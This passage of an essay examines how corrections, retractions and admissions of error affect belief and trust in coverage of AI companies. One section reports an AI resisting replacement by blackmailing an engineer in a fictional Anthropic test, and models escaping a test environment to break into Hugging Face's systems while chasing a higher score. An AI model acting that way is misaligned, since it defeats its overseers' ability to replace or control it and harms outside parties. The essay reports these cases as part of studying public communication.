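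It is also unclear whether corrections make people more careful about what they post. A study published in August 2026 detected no change in what users posted after others had corrected them. A small change could have gone undetected because people's posts vary so much. But it would be unwise to count on corrected users to spread the correction or avoid the next exaggerated headline.

The pause headlines would have been especially hard to correct in this way. A Community Note on one post about a "global freeze" would not have helped viewers of Good Morning America. CNN and AFP supplied text to outlets that chose their own headlines, so neither could have corrected all of them. A note on 6abc's page would have reached only readers who opened it again. Adding the word "option" to the headlines before publication would have been easy.

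Correcting only some headlines can also mislead readers. Researchers have found that when some false headlines carry a warning, people judge the false headlines without one to be more accurate than they otherwise would, as if someone had checked them. If only one outlet had added a note to its pause headline, some readers might have assumed that the headlines without a note were accurate.

### "It was only a test"

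People can also take a correction to rule out more than it does, and a well-known story about Claude shows how easily this could happen.

In May 2025, Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, a report on its tests of two new models. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did so in 84% of trials even when it read in the emails that the new system shared its values.

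The researchers designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Anthropic reported that when Claude had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

Some retellings left out that the company was fictional, which made it sound as if Claude had blackmailed a real engineer at Anthropic. In fact, the engineer, the affair and the emails were all invented, and nobody was blackmailed. A correction shouldn't go further and call the result meaningless, because a test in an invented scenario can still be informative, just as a crash test with dummies is. What the result shows about Claude's behaviour in ordinary use is a matter of judgement.

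The larger danger is that people will dismiss every report of an AI system misbehaving with "it was only a test." In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Next Web, the models were trying to get a higher score on an internal test. Although this also happened during a test, the models broke into a real company's systems.

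Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own that month. Axios reports that it then paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its in-house tests of them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, would work with the independent evaluator METR on an outside review. Companies don't usually take such steps in response to fictional incidents.

It is more useful to ask whether an incident affected anything outside a test than whether it happened in one. The Hugging Face break-in had effects outside the test, while the blackmail did not. A campaigner who cites both should explain this difference, or a reader who learns that the blackmail was staged may reasonably wonder whether the break-in was too.

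### When warnings make people doubt the truth

That worry has some experimental support. Warnings about misinformation can lead people to reject accurate information as well, which psychologists call the "tainted truth effect."

In a typical experiment, people see or hear about an event and later read a description of it. The description may be accurate, contain some false details, or be too vague to help. Researchers then warn some participants that it contained misinformation, whether or not it did, and test everyone's memory of the original event. Early versions tested Polish students on material such as a lecture about Christopher Columbus. A later online experiment used a political event, a news article about it, and a more varied group of participants.

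The warning helped people reject errors when the article contained them, though it didn't fully restore their memory of the event. When the article was accurate, the false warning made it seem less credible, and people discarded true details they would otherwise have used. They also became less sure of their memories. These effects were weaker than in the earlier studies, so they don't show that one mistaken warning destroys trust in the news.

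Similarly, in the fact-checking experiments described earlier, measures that lowered belief in false claims often lowered belief in true ones too. The tainted truth experiments found that a false warning can also lower belief in true claims. Someone who announces that "the media got the Anthropic story wrong" is giving a vague warning about a lot of coverage, much of it accurate. If these results carry over, some readers will also doubt the reports about Hugging Face more, but nobody has tested this with news about AI companies.

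ControlAI gives readers both kinds of warning. It tells them to look at the source material, which is excellent advice and would lead them to the passages that ControlAI left out. It also tells them that these companies use vagueness as a deliberate strategy. A reader who believes this may dismiss whatever Anthropic says next, including an accurate disclosure that its own model has done something dangerous.

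A specific correction avoids most of this. For the June headlines, it could have read, "Anthropic did not call for a pause now. It wants leading developers to have a verifiable way to pause together, and says it expects it would join if the others did." That is too long for a headline but short enough for a social media post, and it corrects the false claim without casting doubt on anything else.

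## What admitting an error costs the person who made it

When a campaigner withdraws an accusation against an AI company, readers learn that the company was innocent and that the campaigner was wrong. The correction could therefore reduce the trust that made people listen to the campaigner. Researchers have measured how admitting an error affects trust in a news organisation and in scientists, and their results seem to conflict.

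### A broadcaster retracts a story

In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed that included a tweet from the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, about a man who had supposedly left Toronto to become an executioner for ISIS. The researchers adapted this from a real case, in which the New York Times had to retract the core of a podcast series. Hardly any participants probably knew about the retraction, since only six of 253 people in a separate survey could identify it.

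Participants rated how accurate the claim was and how much they trusted the CBC to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. They then saw one of five versions of a second feed, assigned at random. One version did not mention the story again. One included a tweet in which the CBC admitted that its reporting "fell short of our standards", another included a critic's tweet asking why it had published such an unreliable source, and the last two included both tweets, in different orders. Participants then repeated their ratings. The table shows differences from the group that saw nothing more about the story, on four-point scales.

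| Second feed | Gain in accurate belief | Loss of trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Critic's tweet | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Retraction, then critic | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Critic, then retraction | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Without any correction, 63% of participants thought the claim was somewhat or very accurate. The figure was 53% after the critic's tweet and 19% after the retraction. In standard deviations, the retraction improved belief by 0.91 and reduced trust by 0.12, so the benefit was more than seven times the cost. (The paper gives the interval for the 0.11-point loss as 0.06 to 0.11. This is probably a misprint, because the standard error implies roughly 0.05 to 0.17.)

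Corrections reduced trust in the CBC most among people with the highest general trust in the media. If campaigners' audiences behave the same way, campaigners who issue corrections will lose the most trust among their most loyal readers.

The experiment covered one obscure story and an outlet that few Americans feel strongly about. Participants gave their final ratings straight after the second feed, so nobody knows whether trust in the CBC recovered, or whether an outlet that keeps correcting itself eventually gains more trust than it loses. The comparison group never learned that the story was wrong, so the 0.11-point loss of trust is the difference between admitting an error and having it go unnoticed.

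Some of the loss of trust may come from reminding people that false stories circulate, rather than from admitting fault. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile, with 1,472 people, in which political fact-checks corrected false beliefs but also made people trust the news less and think it more biased.

### Scientists who say they were wrong

In a survey reported in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, a surprising number of researchers said they had lost confidence in one of their own findings, but few had said so publicly. About a quarter of those surveyed worried about how others would see such an admission, according to Social Science Space (2021).

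These worries may be exaggerated. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) asked people to read an interview with a fictional psychologist, Dr Romberg, about one of his old studies. Depending on the version, he said either that the results were "probably not quite right" or that the study had no weaknesses. He also said he would adopt none, some or many of the reforms psychologists were then discussing, such as publishing his data.

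Among the 337 people in the first study, self-criticism slightly raised ratings of Romberg's integrity and benevolence but had no detectable effect on ratings of his expertise or on how credible people expected his future research to be. Whether he accepted reforms mattered much more. On a six-point scale, the credibility of his future work averaged about 2.9 when he rejected the reforms and 4.2 or more when he accepted them. Accepting some reforms worked as well as accepting many.

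A second study found that self-criticism looked beneficial largely because it was compared with a version in which Romberg denied having any doubts. His denial seems to have harmed him more than his admission helped him. In earlier research that Altenmüller and colleagues describe, a science blogger who admitted an error seemed less expert but more honest and well-meaning.

Admitting an error looked better in a later series of five experiments with 2,420 Americans. They read that another team had failed to reproduce a scientist's finding. Depending on the version, the scientist admitted being wrong, insisted that the effect was real or made no comment. People trusted the scientist who admitted the error most. In the last experiment, the no-comment version said that nobody had asked the scientist for a response, and people still trusted the scientist who admitted the error more.

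Other scientists seem to react similarly. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* describes an experiment in which scientists imagined that someone had failed to reproduce either their own finding or another researcher's. The scientists thought better of researchers who admitted being wrong than of those who didn't. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues found that people trusted a scientist more when the scientist was described as intellectually humble, though someone can be humble without having made a mistake.

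### Why the CBC lost trust and the scientists gained it

The most important difference is probably what readers already knew. In the five experiments on failed findings, everyone learned about the failure, so the scientist could only choose how to respond. For the CBC, silence meant readers never heard of the problem.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the retraction also lowered trust in the CBC among people who had seen the critic's tweet, by about 0.08 points compared with people who saw only the tweet. But the critic had only raised questions, and about half of the people who saw only that tweet still believed the story, so for many readers the retraction established the error.

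The studies also measured different kinds of trust. Asking whether a broadcaster reports accurately mostly measures perceived competence, which an error calls into doubt. Researchers also asked about the scientists' honesty and goodwill, and admitting a mistake is good evidence of both. But in the experiments on failed findings, admission raised ratings of the scientists' expertise as well, so this explanation is incomplete too.

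Finally, the CBC is an institution, not an individual. A scientist's admission did not directly raise trust in science as a whole, and in one experiment it slightly reduced support for funding science. If the difference between individuals and institutions matters, an individual author such as Hao may gain more from an admission than a campaign group would. No experiment has tested how either would fare after admitting an error about an AI company.

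Some loss of trust is also reasonable. When the campaigner in the Pellworth example withdrew the accusation, a perfect reasoner became less confident that the campaigner was careful. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* makes the related argument that some forms of openness can reduce trust in science. A campaigner who hides errors to avoid losing trust keeps trust that readers would withdraw if they knew about the errors.

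### The argument for correcting anyway

One argument for correcting errors prominently, even at some cost to the communicator, runs as follows:

1. A company has more reason to keep an expensive promise if breaking it brings criticism that keeping it would avoid.
2. False accusations bring the same criticism to companies that have kept their promises, so they weaken that reason.
3. A prominent correction removes much of the undeserved criticism.
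4. An error costs a communicator more if an opponent finds it than if the communicator admits it.
5. Communicators should therefore correct their errors prominently, even if some readers trust them less afterwards.

An invented example shows how the first three steps work. Larkfield AI has promised to let outsiders test its models, which costs $5 million a year. If it breaks the promise, there is an 80% chance that someone will publicly accuse it, which would cost it $10 million in lost business.

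| Critics | Chance of an accusation if Larkfield keeps its promise | Extra expected cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | $7.0 million |
| Careless, with no corrections | 40% | $4.0 million |
| Careless, with corrections that reach everyone and repair 60% of the damage | 40% | $6.4 million |
| Careless, with the same corrections reaching a tenth of the audience | 40% | $4.2 million |

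Larkfield saves money by breaking its promise whenever the last column is below $5 million. Careless criticism therefore changes its decision, and corrections change it back only if enough people see them. False accusations could also lead the public to ignore true ones, a harm the table doesn't include.

The logic is sound, but nobody has measured whether AI companies respond this way. The effect would be small if customers hardly cared about broken promises. In an online discussion of Anthropic, one participant contrasted AI companies with financial auditors, who can go out of business if people stop trusting them. If AI companies face much less of this pressure, they have less incentive to keep their promises to begin with, so a false accusation does less to weaken it.

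The argument also needs adjusting when the company never made the promise, as may be the case with model testing in Britain. A company that is blamed anyway might promise less, or it might start stating clearly what it has and hasn't promised. The second response would be an improvement, but an accidental benefit doesn't justify the accusation.

### Does it pay to confess first?

Freitag and colleagues provide little support for the fourth step. Trust in the CBC fell by 0.11 points when it retracted a story, but by only 0.06 when a critic questioned the story and the CBC said nothing. Retracting before the critic's tweet had no measurable advantage over retracting afterwards. The tweet lowered trust by about 0.06 points whether or not the CBC had already retracted.

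This test isn't decisive, because the critic asked questions but proved nothing, and both tweets appeared in the same feed, so participants had little reason to notice who had spoken first. The experiment also had no version in which someone proved the story false while the CBC defended it. The studies of scientists come closer to testing that, and in them refusing to admit the error did harm the scientist's reputation.

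The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that once readers know about an error, admitting it is better than denying it. It doesn't show whether to admit an error that nobody has noticed. If there is a 20% chance that an opponent will prove the error, and admitting it means losing 0.11 points, then doing so is worthwhile only if exposure would mean losing more than 0.55 points (0.11 ÷ 0.20), five times the CBC's loss.

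So a purely selfish communicator could reasonably keep quiet about an obscure mistake. The better reasons to correct it are that readers believe something false and that the accused company may suffer for something it didn't do. The News Co/Lab, a partner in the CBC study, similarly concluded in an article for Nieman Lab that journalists should be willing to risk a short-term loss of credibility.

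### What a company can do with a critic's mistake

Campaigners may still worry that a company will use one admitted error to dismiss a sound case. The risk grows with the number of claims in a post. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a post with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 40 claims has an 87% chance.

In November 2025, Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, published a long post arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy, covering its promises, governance, lobbying and treatment of departing staff. An Anthropic employee replied that several claims came from people known to have lied about the company, and that private information pointed "in very different directions". Outsiders can't check either statement. The employee accepted some of the underlying facts but rejected Samin's interpretation, and later disputed specific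 claims about a California AI bill. Those later objections were more useful because readers could compare them with the public record.

Samin had to withdraw a quotation from the post. It was attributed to an Anthropic employee and said that the company wanted to stay near, but not at, the front of AI development, but the words were another person's recollection of a conversation. When a reader pointed this out, Samin checked with that person, deleted the quotation and apologised in a comment. The error doesn't refute the rest of the post, which gave other evidence about what Anthropic's leaders had told people.

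Silently deleting the misquotation would have given Anthropic's defenders a stronger complaint, since they could have criticised both the error and the attempt to hide it. Communicators who fear that opponents will use their errors against them therefore have more reason to check claims before publication than to hide mistakes afterwards.

The other worry is that a company can keep its commitments vague, take credit for them and then blame critics for misreading them. Samin reported that two early investors believed, after talking with Anthropic's chief executive, that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released a model that it said pushed that frontier. Some employees said the company had never explicitly committed to holding back, and that this had only been its general strategy at the time.

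Samin's post quotes a list of possible explanations, including that the investors read too much into the conversations, that the chief executive changed his mind, and that he was deliberately vague or lied. The public evidence doesn't settle which is right, so a critic who writes "Anthropic broke its promise" has picked one without proof. Whichever is right, the critic could accurately write that two investors understood Anthropic to have ruled this out, that Anthropic published no such promise, and that it later did it.

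Companies share the responsibility for such misunderstandings. In the discussion of the British testing promise, one participant argued that AI companies should dispel widely held myths about what they have promised. Another agreed that they have some duty to do this, but not to rebut every rumour. That seems right, and it means that someone correcting a misreading can fairly add that the company's wording helped cause it, as Malwarebytes did with Google's settings.

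### A public list of mistakes

Some writers keep a list of their errors. Scott Alexander's *Mistakes* page on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, has 57 numbered and dated entries, the latest from December 2023. He says it is meant to acknowledge his errors and help readers judge his credibility. It covers cases where someone convinced him that he was fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post, and leaves out small slips and failed predictions.

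The entries explain in some detail what was wrong. In one, Alexander withdraws a claim to have won a bet about progress in AI image generation, because a larger survey found that too few of the pictures matched their descriptions. In another, he admits describing a medical study "very unfairly negatively". He had said the study didn't report its main result properly, but it did.

The list also shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as a mistake. In June 2022, Alexander apologised for misdescribing the views of Michael Shellenberger, a candidate for governor of California who had rejected the description. A year later, after reading Shellenberger's book, Alexander decided that his original description had been right. He added this to the entry instead of deleting it. Campaigners could face the same problem if they withdraw an accusation just because a company denies it.

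Another entry corrects several facts in a post about how slowly the US drug regulator approved a treatment for babies. Alexander cut his estimate of the delay from about 20 years to about five, but still called it outrageous. He notes in the entry that some readers he trusts think he conceded too little. The Center for AI Safety also kept the conclusion in its newsletter after revising the evidence, but didn't tell readers that anyone disagreed.

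A list like this includes only errors that the writer accepts, and readers can't tell from it how often the writer is wrong unless they know how many claims the writer made. It also does little for people who read the original post and never look at the list, so the post still needs a dated note.

### Fewer accusations, each better documented

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, criticised Samin's post in a comment. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. He agreed that the post contained evidence of "various shady things", but thought it was written more to lower trust in Anthropic than to understand the company. He wanted critics to name a standard of behaviour and compare companies with it. He argued that calling a company "untrustworthy" means little unless the critic says whether they are comparing it with other AI companies, companies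 in general or something else.

Samin replied that a conclusion doesn't always need nuance to be true, and that "untrustworthy" can be a fair description of a whole organisation. He said he had gone beyond the facts because employees who could explain away each incident might not have considered what the incidents suggested together. He offered to edit anything unfair and asked for discussion of the facts instead of the author. Ngo had also speculated about whether Samin's Russian background explained his suspicion of powerful institutions, and Samin objected to this as an attack on his ethnic origin.

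When Samin asked for an example, Ngo listed six statements that mixed evidence with inference. One was that Anthropic was now "basically just as focused on commercializing its products". Ngo said this could depend on how the company divided its staff, computing power and executives' time, and that readers couldn't tell whether Samin knew any of this. He would have preferred fewer claims that Samin could "solidly substantiate", with the inferences kept separate. Ngo admitted that this standard makes criticism harder.

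Samin makes a good point about considering the incidents together. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each 1.5 times as likely if a company is untrustworthy, would multiply the odds that the company is untrustworthy by about 58. But this works only if the pieces are independent and the critic hasn't picked the worst ten from a long record. Many of Samin's claims concern the same few leaders, and Samin doesn't try to list cases in which Anthropic kept its word. Ngo's advice therefore seems right for the accusations themselves. A critic can still argue from a pattern, as long as readers can check each part of it and see where the inference begins.

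No experiment seems to have tested public lists of mistakes or the advice to make fewer accusations. Correction notes have been studied more. In *Explain Yourself*, de Vos, Iordanou and Chinn (2026) studied how correction notes on science and technology stories, and explanations of why such notes are valuable, affect trust in the reporting. But their research concerns news organisations, not campaigners.

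The most promising way to admit an error may be to say what will change. Dr Romberg's willingness to adopt reforms affected his credibility far more than his self-criticism did, and modest reforms were enough. A campaigner who wrongly accused a company of breaking a promise could add, "From now on, I will link to the text of any promise I say a company has broken." Nobody has tested whether this would restore trust in a campaigner, but it would make repeating the mistake harder.
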